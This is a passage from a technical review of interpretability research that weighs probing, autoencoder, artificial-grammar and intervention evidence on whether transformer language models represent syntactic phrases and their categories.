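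They could also edit the structure by subtracting a word's binding to one role and adding its binding to another. The model then behaved as if a modifier had moved from the object to the subject in 98% of cases for adjectives, 89% for prepositional phrases and 96% for relative clauses. Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed.

To move a prepositional phrase, however, the researchers had to change many bindings, one for each word in each affected vector. Accuracy dropped substantially when they edited only the vectors of the words that moved. The model's behaviour depends on which words are in which grammatical positions, and that information is spread over many tokens. The researchers never needed a vector for the whole phrase.

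### What nested phrases would require

In a phrase-structure tree, a phrase can fill a role in a larger phrase. The formalism allows this, because the table for "chase mice" can itself serve as a filler:

1. Bind "chase" and "mice" to roles inside the verb phrase and add the results.
2. Bind that sum, as a whole, to the predicate role of the sentence.
3. Bind "cats" to the subject role and add it.

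Unbinding the predicate role should then return a representation of "chase mice", and unbinding once more should return "mice". The verb phrase would have its own vector, which should be the same in "Dogs chase mice" and "Cats chase mice". That would be direct evidence for an internal state that represents a phrase.

Each level of nesting multiplies the size of the table by the length of a role vector. With 100 numbers per word and two per role, a word five levels down takes up 3,200 numbers. A model with fixed-length hidden states would have to compress this, and the matrix $W$ could in principle describe that compression. Zhang and McCoy state that they use no recursive binding, and they leave syntax trees to later work. The roles used by McCoy and colleagues are also flat. A role like "adjective modifying the object" locates a word in a tree without giving the object phrase a vector.

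### Features for syntactic categories

All the methods so far start from a structure that the researcher has chosen. Sparse autoencoders start from the hidden states. As Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain in *Projecting Assumptions*, such a network encodes each hidden state $x$ as a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from it:

$$z = g(W^\top x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_d$$

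Training makes $\hat{x}$ resemble $x$ while keeping $z$ sparse. Researchers hope that each number in $z$, called a feature, becomes active for one recognisable concept. If a model had a state for "inside a noun phrase", that state might appear as a feature without anyone labelling parse trees.

The closest evidence concerns parts of speech. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) applied an existing autoencoder with 131,072 features to a late layer of Llama-3-8B. For each of 17 parts of speech, they trained a classifier, ranked the features by their weight in it, and kept the fewest top-ranked features needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the words with that part of speech.

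Each part of speech had a group of features rather than a single feature. The groups contained 498 features in total, 12% of which served more than one category. A classifier using only these features tagged about 88% of words correctly, while one using randomly chosen features was right on 24%. The groups also responded to words outside their own categories. For example, features for adjectives were often active on nouns. The groups' average selectivity was 0.27, on a scale where 1 means that a group responds only to its own category and 0.06 means that it doesn't discriminate between categories.

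The baselines make the result less impressive. The model's context-free input vectors also gave 88%, and the layer's raw hidden states gave 92%. Determiners and other small classes needed few features, but Bondielli and colleagues point out that one feature per word can cover a class of only a handful of words, without any feature for the general category. They did not test whether the model uses any of these features.

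There seems to be no equivalent study of phrase categories. It would be harder to design, because the autoencoder processes one token at a time and every word is inside several phrases. "Mice" belongs to a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a sentence, so a feature active on it could represent any of these, or just nouns. A convincing noun-phrase feature would have to be active on "the", "old" and "cat" in "the old cat", but inactive on "old" outside a noun phrase, as in "the cat is old".

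If an autoencoder failed to find a vector for a whole phrase, that would be weak evidence that none exists. Hindupur and colleagues show that each autoencoder design can only detect concepts arranged in certain ways. A common design, TopK, activates the same number of features for every token. This may work poorly for phrases, since a word inside six nested phrases plausibly needs more features than a word inside two.

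### Following constituents through the layers

Span vectors offer a way to extend Derivational Probing from links between words to constituents. Most of the parts are available in the studies above:

1. Take sentences with phrase-structure trees. For every constituent, choose a span of the same length that isn't one, as Toshniwal and colleagues did, and preferably one that crosses a real phrase boundary.
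2. At each layer, compute the same learned average of all the layers up to that point that Derivational Probing uses for words. Build a span vector from the averages for the first and last words.
3. Train one linear classifier to detect constituents and another to name them. Repeat this with random layers and with word vectors alone.
4. Calculate the expected layer separately for noun phrases, verb phrases and clauses, comparing only spans of equal length.

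The choice of span vector in step 2 matters because a linear classifier on joined end points scores each end separately and adds the scores. In (Cats ((chase mice) daily)), "cats" begins a constituent and "mice" ends one, so the classifier can easily accept "cats chase mice", which is not a constituent. The "coherent" vector includes a dot product that can be used to check whether the two ends belong to the same phrase.

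Step 4 deals with the confound in the original results, where links inside noun phrases were also the shortest. As a hint of what to expect, Toshniwal and colleagues found that probes with learned layer weights relied more on lower layers for constituent labels than for semantic roles or coreference. But those weights combine constituents of all sizes, so they don't show whether noun phrases appear in lower layers than the clauses that contain them.

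## Do models trained on artificial grammars represent the grammar's non-terminals?

For English, the phrases counted as correct come from a particular treebank, and linguists disagree about whether some of them exist. Artificial grammars avoid this problem. A researcher writes the rewrite rules, samples millions of strings from them and trains a language model on the strings alone. The researcher knows which non-terminals produced each string, but the training data doesn't include them. The words have no meaning, so a probe can't rely on meaning to recover the structure.

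### The inside-outside algorithm

Researchers often compare these models with a standard parsing method, the inside-outside algorithm, which James Baker published in 1979. It applies to grammars in which every rule has a probability. Take a grammar with two rules for building phrases:

- VP → Adverb VP, with probability 0.2
- VP → VP Adverb, with probability 0.3

With the remaining probability of 0.5, a VP is just the word "knocked". An Adverb is "intentionally" or "twice", with probability 0.5 each. This grammar generates "intentionally knocked twice" in two ways, one for each of its meanings.

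The inside probability of a non-terminal over a span is the probability that the non-terminal generates exactly those words. The algorithm starts with single words and works up to longer spans. A VP generates "knocked twice" with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, which is the probability of the rule times the inside probabilities of the two parts. The whole string has two possible splits, so the algorithm adds them: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.075 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.015. In general, for a non-terminal $A$ over words $i$ to $j$,

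$$\text{inside}(A,i,j)=\sum_{A \to BC}\ \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} P(A \to BC)\;\text{inside}(B,i,k)\;\text{inside}(C,k+1,j)$$

The outside probability is the probability of generating the words around the span and leaving a gap that the non-terminal would fill. The algorithm calculates it from the top down. For a VP over "knocked twice", the larger VP must use the first rule and the adverb must be "intentionally", so the outside probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

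| Span, as a VP | Inside | Outside | Inside × outside | Chance that it is in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intentionally knocked | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.0075 | 50% |
| knocked twice | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.0075 | 50% |
| intentionally knocked twice | 0.015 | 1 | 0.015 | 100% |

The last column is the product divided by 0.015, the probability of the whole string. The two readings are equally probable because each uses both rules once.

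Outside probabilities also predict missing words. If we hide "twice", the outside probability at its position is 0.03 for an Adverb and 0 for a VP, so the missing word must be an adverb.

A long sentence can have an enormous number of possible trees, but the algorithm needs only one pair of numbers for each span and non-terminal. A model that ran it would therefore have an internal state for every candidate phrase, including those that are not in the tree.

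### Reading the symbols above each word

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) builds grammars with seven levels, from a root symbol down to the words. Each level has its own symbols, and each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the level below. The five main grammars have only three symbols at every level below the root, so the vocabulary is three words. A typical string has 200 to 300 words. Any short stretch fits many rules, so finding the phrases usually requires considering the whole string.

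They trained transformers of the size of the smallest GPT-2 to predict the next word, and then tried to read off each word's ancestors, the non-terminals above it at every level. Because the models read only from left to right, Allen-Zhu and Li let the probe combine hidden states from the whole string, including later words. For word $i$, its scores for the possible non-terminals are

$$G_i = \sum_{r}\sum_{k} w_{r,\,i \to k}\; f_r(h_k)$$

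Here $h_k$ is the last-layer hidden state of word $k$, and each of the 16 functions $f_r$ is linear. The weights $w$ depend only on the positions $i$ and $k$, so the probe can learn which positions matter on average but can't adjust the weights to the phrase boundaries in a particular string. The table shows the probe's accuracy (%) on the hardest of the five grammars.

| Model | Level 1 (just above the words) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (just below the root) |
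|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original design | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2 with relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT-2 with fixed, uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Random weights | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

An untrained network gives 68.6% for the top level. The trained model with the original GPT-2 design scores 17 points higher there, and the trained version with relative positions scores 25 points higher. In the middle of the tree, training adds about 50 points. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

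DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, is also trained to fill in masked words. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that such models learn the upper levels less well because they can usually predict a masked word from its neighbours without working out the whole tree. That is plausible, but the table shows one of only two grammars on which DeBERTa does clearly worse in this test. On the other three main grammars, the probe recovers every level from DeBERTa with at least 99% accuracy.

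The explanation is also more about the training task than the architecture. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mezard and colleagues (2025) trained bidirectional transformers to identify the root symbol of artificial trees, and found evidence that the models approximate the exact inference algorithm. But the trees all had the same shape, so the models didn't have to work out where the phrases were.

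### The symbol at the end of the phrase

A probe that combines hidden states from the whole string can't show where a symbol is encoded. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore restricted the probe to a single word, or to that word and its two neighbours. In the GPT models, the restricted probe identified a phrase's non-terminal almost perfectly at the phrase's last word. DeBERTa did not encode the higher-level symbols there.

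This is much closer to an internal state for a phrase than anything that was found with the English probes. Several phrases can end at the same word, and the probe can recover each phrase's symbol from the hidden state of that word or its immediate neighbours. A left-to-right model can evidently keep nested phrases distinct within the hidden states of a few adjacent words.

The restricted probe is given that a phrase ends at the word, so Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether a probe can detect the phrase ends themselves. With access to all hidden states, this probe scored between 98.3% and 100% on the hardest grammar. At the top level, it scored 99.7% on the trained model and 99.4% on a model with random weights. Both scores are high because hardly any words end such a long phrase, so answering "no" is nearly always right. The second-lowest level is more informative, with scores of 98.3% for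 the trained model and 85.6% for random weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li then looked at the model's attention. Words attend more to some distances than others, so they subtracted the average attention for each distance. In what remained, words at the ends of phrases attended most strongly to the nearest earlier phrase ends. A parser needs this kind of connection because, to join two neighbouring phrases at the last word of the second, it has to look up the first phrase's symbol at that phrase's last word. They take this as strong evidence that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, the general technique of storing and reusing partial results that inside-outside uses.

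The fixed-attention row weakens this argument. Each attention head in that model averages a set number of previous words, whatever they are, so it can't single out the ends of phrases. Yet non-terminals are just as readable from this model as from the one with relative positions, and it predicts the next word better than the original GPT-2 design. Attention to phrase ends may help prediction, since the model with relative positions predicts better still, but a transformer doesn't need it to represent non-terminals.

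### What a transformer could compute

*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) proved that a transformer can run the inside-outside algorithm exactly. For sentences of up to $L$ words, its construction has $2L-1$ layers. Each of the lower layers computes the inside probabilities of spans one word longer than those in the layer below. The upper layers then compute the outside probabilities, from the longest spans to the shortest. Each hidden state stores the probabilities of all the spans that start or end at its word.

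The construction would require a very large model for English. Zhao and colleagues used a grammar with 1,600 non-terminals, learned from the Penn Treebank. With this grammar, the construction needs about 50 layers, 1,600 attention heads per layer and hidden states of 80,000 numbers for a 25-word sentence. BERT-base has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and hidden states of 768 numbers.

An approximate version of the algorithm is closer to a realistic size. It keeps only the 20 most common phrase symbols, along with 45 symbols that produce single words, and compresses the calculations into 15 heads. Its F1 for brackets on the Penn Treebank is 71.3, compared with 78.8 for the full algorithm. It still needs about 50 layers for a 25-word sentence.

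They also proved that no method can predict masked words better than inside-outside when the text comes from a probabilistic grammar. Training should therefore move a model's predictions toward the algorithm's, but it doesn't favour the algorithm itself, because any calculation with the same predictions would do equally well.

### How much of the algorithm do probes find?

To see what training produces, Zhao and colleagues generated text from their English grammar and trained RoBERTa-style models on it. The sentences follow English phrase patterns but make no sense. One probe predicted changes in depth between neighbouring word pairs, as Vilares and colleagues had done for English. Another used the hidden states of a span's first and last words to predict the probability, computed by the inside-outside algorithm, that the span was a phrase.

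The next table shows a linear probe's F1 for brackets on artificial text, and the correlation between predicted and true span probabilities on Penn Treebank sentences. In each pair of correlations, the first is for a linear probe and the second is for a small neural network.

| Layers in the model | F1 for brackets | Correlation, 2-word spans | Correlation, 10-word spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.48 / 0.68 |
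| 3 | 70.0 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.51 / 0.75 |
| 6 | 71.2 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.51 / 0.78 |
| 12 | 71.3 | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.51 / 0.77 |

Inside-outside itself, with the true grammar, has an F1 of 81.6 on this text. Input vectors without context stay below 41.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that training encourages the model to approximate inside-outside. The similarity between the rows makes this doubtful. Adding layers beyond the third barely improves the score. A single layer can combine information from different words only once, whereas the construction builds up long spans over dozens of layers. If a one-layer model reaches 63.2, most of the gain over the input vectors doesn't require anything like the full algorithm.

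The best evidence for long spans comes from the neural network probe, which is less trustworthy than the linear probe. It raises the correlation for ten-word spans from 0.51 to 0.77. But its best selectivity on the bracketing task was 16 points, compared with 21 for the linear probe, so it was better at learning arbitrary labels.

Neither probe identifies a non-terminal. The bracketing score ignores labels, and the target for a span is the highest probability of any non-terminal over that span. Of the three things this report asks about, Zhao and colleagues tested for brackets, while Allen-Zhu and Li tested for labels and, at the ends of phrases, for something like an internal state.

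### Loss plateaus and hidden symbols

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses a grammar simple enough that one can calculate in advance how well a model should predict at each stage of learning. The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols per level. Each non-terminal has 2 rules that produce two symbols and 16 that produce three. Training sentences use both kinds of rule equally often. They have between 8 and 27 words and 1,872 possible tree shapes.

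The model reads all but the last word of a sentence and predicts that word. Parley tested it on 27-word sentences, in which every rule produces three symbols. Only about one training sentence in 8,000 has this shape.

The test loss, a measure of prediction error, fell in steps with long plateaus between them. On the first plateau, the model relies on the two words before the missing one. It can't tell whether the last three words form a phrase, or whether the last two form a phrase that happens to follow another. In bits, the loss should be about

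$$\log_2(vf) + (1-f)$$

where $v = 8$ is the number of symbols and $f = 1/4$ is the share of all possible pairs and triples that the grammar allows. This gives 1.75 bits, compared with 3 for a blind guess among eight words. The second term is the cost of the confusion about phrases. Without it, the loss would be 1 bit, which is the next plateau.

Each further step should require a symbol higher or farther back in the tree. Parley tested this with linear probes on the last word of each phrase, using models saved during each plateau.

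| Plateau | Information the prediction needs | Newly readable symbol | Training step of the saved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | the two preceding words | – | 1,024 |
| 1b | whether the last three words form a phrase | the one above words 22–24 | 16,384 |
| 2 | the phrases within the last nine words | the one above words 19–21 | 262,144 |
| 3 | the whole sentence | the one above words 1–9 | 2,097,152 |

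The symbols became readable in the expected order. On plateau 1b, for instance, recognising words 22–24 as a phrase makes it very likely that the last three words are also a phrase. This ordering is better evidence than a high probe score alone, because Parley's theory links each symbol to a specific improvement in prediction.

In both 6-layer and 12-layer models, the most abstract of the three symbols, the one above words 1–9, became fully readable at about the middle layer and remained so in later layers. Parley also trained probes to predict the missing word from the hidden state at the final position. In fully trained models, these probes kept improving through the second half of the network. Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass, which builds phrases from the bottom up, and the second half as the outside pass, which uses them to work out the missing word.

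For models trained on only one tree shape, three layers were enough to reach the best possible loss, and after each layer the probe reached the loss of the corresponding plateau. With varying shapes, three-layer models never reached the best possible loss, even after about ten million steps. The extra layers therefore seem to be needed to work out the tree, not just to apply the rules.

The evidence for the outside pass is less direct than for the inside pass. Parley found that predictions improve layer by layer, but it did not measure outside probabilities, and other ways of using the phrase symbols would also produce this improvement. The probes tested only for symbols in the correct tree, whereas inside-outside also assigns inside probabilities to phrases that fit locally but not in the sentence as a whole. Finding such a phrase in the lower layers, and seeing it fade in the upper ones,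 would be much stronger evidence for this algorithm.

*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) also found that information used by parsing algorithms builds up across layers, from local patterns to a summary of the wider context. The order in which models learn a grammar during training is less settled. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's runs, the lowest non-terminals were 99.5% readable after 2,500 steps, while the highest were no more readable than in an untrained network. But *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2025) found that models learn the parts of a grammar in parallel, unlike children, who master simple structures first. The tasks may explain the difference, since Parley scored only the last word, and distant phrases help little with that word until the model has learned the nearby ones.

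### A separate space for each non-terminal

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu et al., June 2026) describes a transformer that represents non-terminals in an especially tidy way. The transformer handles grammars of a fixed depth in which no symbol can contain another copy of itself.

The construction divides the hidden state into blocks, one for each possible tree shape, and each block has a separate coordinate for each level of the grammar. One attention head per shape collects the parts of a phrase, using fixed weights that depend only on position. A small network then looks up these parts in a stored list of rules and writes the parent symbol into the coordinate for the next level. After one transformer layer for each level of the grammar, further layers compute which words can come next. Because non-terminals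 at different levels have their own directions in the hidden state, a linear probe could separate them.

The number of layers depends on the depth of the grammar and not on the length of the sentence, which is a large saving over the construction by Zhao and colleagues. The cost is in width. If every non-terminal can have two or three children, the number of shapes grows as

$$N_{n+1} = N_n^2 + N_n^3, \qquad N_1 = 2$$

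Two levels of rules allow 12 shapes, and three levels, as in Parley's grammar, allow 1,872. The construction would need at least 1,872 × 3 = 5,616 numbers per hidden state for that many shapes, while Parley's six-layer model used 512. For six levels, as in the grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li, the formula gives about $10^{88}$ shapes. Their grammars allow somewhat fewer because some symbols have rules of only one length, but the trained models clearly use a more compact method.

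Nandakumar and colleagues present their result as a theoretical account of why linear probes work on such models. The result shows that the architecture allows non-terminals to have their own subspaces. But this is an existence proof, so it establishes only that some setting of the weights would work, and training may arrive at a completely different one. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown how training produces compressed, overlapping representations. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), which gives an exact construction for transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, likewise cautions that showing what transformers can express doesn't show what they learn.

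### From artificial grammars to English

The artificial grammars are harder than English in one respect, which limits what we can infer from them. They have only three words and dozens of misleading local patterns, so a model can hardly predict well without working out the phrases, while English offers many easier clues. Allen-Zhu and Li also built a grammar from 156 common rules in the Penn Treebank, with parts of speech in place of words. A transformer with only 135,000 parameters learned to generate valid strings from it about 95% of the time. They considered this grammar too easy to be useful for studying the model's internals and didn't probe for its non-terminals. A model trained on English may therefore have less need to represent phrases than one trained on their harder grammars.

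The small vocabulary is probably the least serious difference. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each of the three words with a class of interchangeable words, giving a vocabulary of up to 300 words. The models still learned the grammar, and their input vectors grouped the words by class. But real words in the same class, such as the verbs "eat" and "sleep", are not interchangeable. They combine with different words, and their meanings help a reader guess what belongs together.

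The grammars' fixed depth matters more, because each non-terminal occurs at only one level and two nested phrases therefore never have the same label. English has VPs inside VPs and clauses inside clauses, so a model of English would have to distinguish several phrases of the same category. The main experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Parley avoid this problem by design.

The probes also rely on a lot of information about the grammar. They are trained on examples labelled with non-terminals, as English probes are, and Parley's probes read from positions where a particular phrase always ends. This is reasonable when the researcher wrote the grammar. In English, however, a probe that fails at the end of a verb phrase might be reading from the wrong position or testing for a category that the model divides up differently.

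Zhao and colleagues came closest to real English. They trained both a language model and a linear probe only on artificial text, then tested the probe on Penn Treebank sentences. Its F1 for brackets was 64.3, compared with less than 40 for a baseline that always branches right. The patterns that the model and probe learned from meaningless text therefore carried over to real sentences, but this doesn't show that a model trained on real text learns the same patterns.

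Artificial grammars could also answer this report's main question more directly than English can. A researcher could choose one symbol in each rule as its head, convert the trees to dependencies and train a structural probe only on the dependency distances. Because the true non-terminals are known, the researcher could then check whether the probe's errors depend on them when the dependency distance, the number of words in between and the words themselves stay the same. Allen-Zhu and Li, Zhao and colleagues, and Parley all probed for phrase structure directly, so their results don't show what a dependency-trained probe would have found in the same models.

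## Do models use the phrase structure that probes find?

A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain some information, but not that the model's output depends on it. A phrase boundary could be readable from a hidden state without affecting the output. If the model does use the boundary, altering it in the hidden state should change the output.

The full stop after a sentence may be a case of the first kind. McCoy and colleagues trained networks to write a sentence's bracketed phrase-structure tree from the full stop's hidden state. The networks did better when given numbered word positions in place of that hidden state than when given grammatical roles. The researchers suggest that the networks built the tree by learning to parse the word order stored in the hidden state.

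### Erasing phrase boundaries

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT needs phrase boundaries to predict words. Linear probes on the last layer detected the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy and the ends with 83%, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then trained a classifier, removed the direction it relied on from the hidden states, and repeated this until no classifier beat that baseline. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words from the altered hidden states.

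| Information erased | Word visible: before / erased / random | Word masked: before / erased / random |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase starts | 94.0 / 94.2 / 93.8 | 57.7 / 56.9 / 57.5 |
| Phrase ends | 94.0 / 94.3 / 93.9 | 57.7 / 56.2 / 57.3 |
| Parts of speech | 94.1 / 61.9 / 89.7 | 57.0 / 33.3 / 54.6 |

BERT needs little syntax to predict a word it can see, so the results for masked words are more relevant. For those words, erasing information about phrase ends from the last layer lowered performance by 1.5 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.4. The last layer therefore seems to rely only slightly on phrase boundaries. Among earlier layers, erasing this information had the largest effect around layers 5 to 7, which suggests that BERT uses it before the last layer.

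This erasure method can do too much damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that using it to erase dependency labels hurt BERT less than removing the same number of random directions. Erasing the labels with a more precise method lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while the random control lowered it only to 94.0%, so BERT seems to use dependency labels. They didn't retest phrase boundaries, partly because the data was unavailable. Excessive damage is unlikely to explain the phrase-boundary result, since the random control in that test was almost harmless. But the method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so BERT may still have had the boundaries in another form.

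### Probe scores and grammatical choices in 32 models

If models use the syntax that probes find, models with higher probe scores might also make better grammatical choices. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian et al., 2025) tested this on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one process text from left to right, seven are bidirectional, and four are T5 models, which process the input with one network and generate the output with another.

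The grammatical test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs and covers 13 phenomena. Each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, such as "The girls saw themselves" and "The girls saw herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntactic probes on dependency trees that an automatic parser had produced for the Penn Treebank:

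- the structural probe
- an orthogonal version, which can only rotate the hidden states and rescale each coordinate
- a head-word probe, which uses distances to choose each word's head

They subtracted each word's input vector from its hidden state to reduce the influence of word meaning, and chose layers by their scores on the treebank.

A model with better hidden states might do well on both tests for reasons unrelated to syntax. The researchers therefore added a control probe that predicts the distance between two words' GloVe vectors, which ignore context. They used only word pairs with the same part of speech so that the control wouldn't pick up syntactic categories.

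They then predicted BLiMP accuracy from each probe's score on the acceptable sentences. A slope of 0.133 means that a 10-point increase in UUAS predicts a 1.3-point increase in BLiMP accuracy.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² | Slope with the control probe added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.109 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.102 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | −0.048 |

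None of these relationships is significant. With 32 models, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant, and the structural probe's works out to about 0.28. A modest relationship may still exist, but at that size it would explain only about 8% of the variation between models.

Of the 13 phenomena, only anaphor agreement, the choice between forms like "themselves" and "herself", had a significant relationship with a syntactic probe. After correction for multiple tests, the relationship was significant for both the structural probe (p = 0.019) and the orthogonal probe (p = 0.002). Agarwal and colleagues think this may be a coincidence. The probes didn't predict subject–verb agreement, which should depend on syntax at least as much. The control probe also significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, even though its training task has nothing to do with grammar, so one significant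 result is weak evidence. But adding the control probe barely changed the slope for anaphor agreement, from 0.165 to 0.168, so whatever the control probe measures doesn't explain that result. I would still treat it as a chance finding until someone replicates it on other models.

An overall score might be too coarse, since which sentence in a pair is acceptable often depends on a single link. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe found that critical link, such as the one from subject to verb, in four difficult sets of sentence pairs. Two sets tested subject–verb agreement, and two tested filler-gap dependencies, such as the one between "what" and "saw" in "what she saw". In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only about 40 to 60% of pairs. Often the probe found the link but the model preferred the unacceptable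 sentence, or the reverse.

This is close to what we would expect if the two were unrelated. If the probe finds the link in a share $p$ of sentences and the model is right in a share $q$, unrelated outcomes would match at a rate of

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

For a model that gets half the pairs right, this is 50% however accurate the probe is.

Whole-tree scores for individual sentences didn't help much either. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher UUAS on the pairs they got right.

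### Is the problem syntax, probes or dependency trees?

These results are not good evidence that the models lack syntax. Agarwal and colleagues note that the models' high BLiMP scores suggest they learned syntax effectively. The researchers also compared models without changing any hidden states, much as *Derivational Probing* did in its agreement experiment. So every model might depend on its subject–verb links, while differences in BLiMP accuracy come from something else, such as training data.

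The results are evidence against using a dependency probe's score to grade a model's grammar. The critical-edge test is the stronger evidence because it examines the link that should matter. One possible explanation is that a model carries the subject's number forward to the verb without encoding the link between them as a distance, so the probe could fail on a sentence that the model handles well.

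The study didn't probe phrase structure, so it leaves open whether dependency trees are the wrong target. A phrase-structure probe might do better on some phenomena, such as the use of words like "ever". These usually need a negative word whose scope includes them, so "No student that I know has ever failed" is fine, but "A student that no teacher knows has ever failed" is not. Linguists often define scope by the phrases in a tree. I see less reason to expect an improvement for subject–verb agreement. Training the linear probes of Arps and colleagues on the same 32 models would be a simple way to find out, although a correlation across the models wouldn't establish that any of them uses phrases.

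### Which words do people and models delete?

Behaviour can provide evidence of constituents without a probe. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) told people and language models that John has a special way of speaking and would say "she had" for "She had an idea". They then asked what he would say for "We put some orders together". The instructions don't mention phrases or deletion. The answer "We put together" removes a constituent, "some orders", while "We put some" does not.

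The first experiment used sentences from English and Chinese treebanks. Thirty native speakers of each language did 24 tests each, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT did 7,200 tests per language. The people and ChatGPT both removed whole constituents more often than chance. On other sentences with the same structure and word order in both languages, native Chinese speakers removed a constituent 93% of the time in English and 97% in Chinese. ChatGPT did so 87% of the time in English but only 43% in Chinese. In a second experiment, where the demonstration could remove any kind of constituent, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave results generally consistent with ChatGPT's.

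For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on the task, using word vectors and word positions. After one demonstration, it was not significantly better than chance, and it needed about 50 demonstrations to match people and ChatGPT. So those cues alone are not enough to learn the task from one example. But the network had no previous training on ordinary text, so its failure doesn't prove that ChatGPT's advantage comes from syntax.

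The task also gives some evidence about categories. Suppose the demonstration removes a noun phrase directly under a verb phrase, and the test sentence's verb phrase contains "for the future". A person or model could follow a category rule and remove the noun phrase "the future", or follow a position rule and remove "for the future", which is directly under the verb phrase. In English, people and ChatGPT both favoured the position rule, while in Chinese both slightly favoured the category rule. However, in sentences like these, dropping everything after the verb can give the same result as the position rule.

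Finally, Liu and colleagues paired each test sentence with many demonstrations and searched for the binary tree whose constituents accounted for the most deletions. In their illustration, participants delete "the cat" from "John found the cat" 530 times, "found the cat" 440 times and "John found" 30 times. The tree (John (found (the cat))) accounts for 97% of these deletions, and ((John found) (the cat)) for 56%. For the real sentences, the best trees accounted for about 80% of the deletions by people and by ChatGPT. Searching for the best tree guarantees some fit, but both this share and the trees' similarity to the treebank's trees were significantly above chance.

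A comment under Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) objects that constituents are also groups of words that make sense together and often occur together. A model could pick the most "chunk-like" string without having a tree. Liu and colleagues partly answer this objection with their finding that ChatGPT still favoured constituents in grammatical nonsense. But nonsense sentences keep common patterns, such as a determiner before a noun, so they don't rule out this explanation.

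Removing "some orders" or "for the future" also doesn't favour phrase structure over dependencies, because both phrases are complete subtrees in a dependency tree. The verb phrase "found the cat" is not a complete subtree, but Liu and colleagues count both kinds of phrase together. A separate rate for phrases that the dependency tree lacks would be much more informative about non-terminals, and their existing data might be enough to calculate it.

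### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by editing that representation and measuring the model's output. Chen and Chin patched activations but measured probe distances instead of behaviour. In an earlier experiment on BERT, *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) edited representations and measured behaviour, using sentences like "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy". The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should be "is", to agree with "skater". If BERT wrongly placed the verb inside the clause, it should be more likely to predict "are", to agree with "officers".

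They first trained linear classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside. The training data included pairs like "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so the same word appeared both inside and outside a relative clause. They used only past-tense verbs, which look the same for singular and plural subjects, to keep agreement information out of the classifiers.

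Suppose one classifier's direction is $w$, with length 1, and positive values mean "inside". The two edited versions of a hidden state $h$ are

$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha\,|w \cdot h|\,w, \qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha\,|w \cdot h|\,w$$

$h_N$ is the part of $h$ that the classifier doesn't use, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. So $h^{+}$ encodes "inside" and $h^{-}$ encodes "outside", whatever $h$ encoded before. The experiment used eight directions at once, with $\alpha = 4$. It edited only the masked verb's hidden state, one layer at a time, then ran the later layers and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". Edits in random subspaces served as a control.

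Every layer encoded the boundary of the relative clause, but the edits changed agreement as English grammar predicts only in the middle layers. In BERT-base, directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, so they were not tied to one word pattern. This is good evidence that BERT uses a clause boundary, but it doesn't establish a non-terminal, because a dependency tree also marks the words in a relative clause, as the subtree under the clause's verb.

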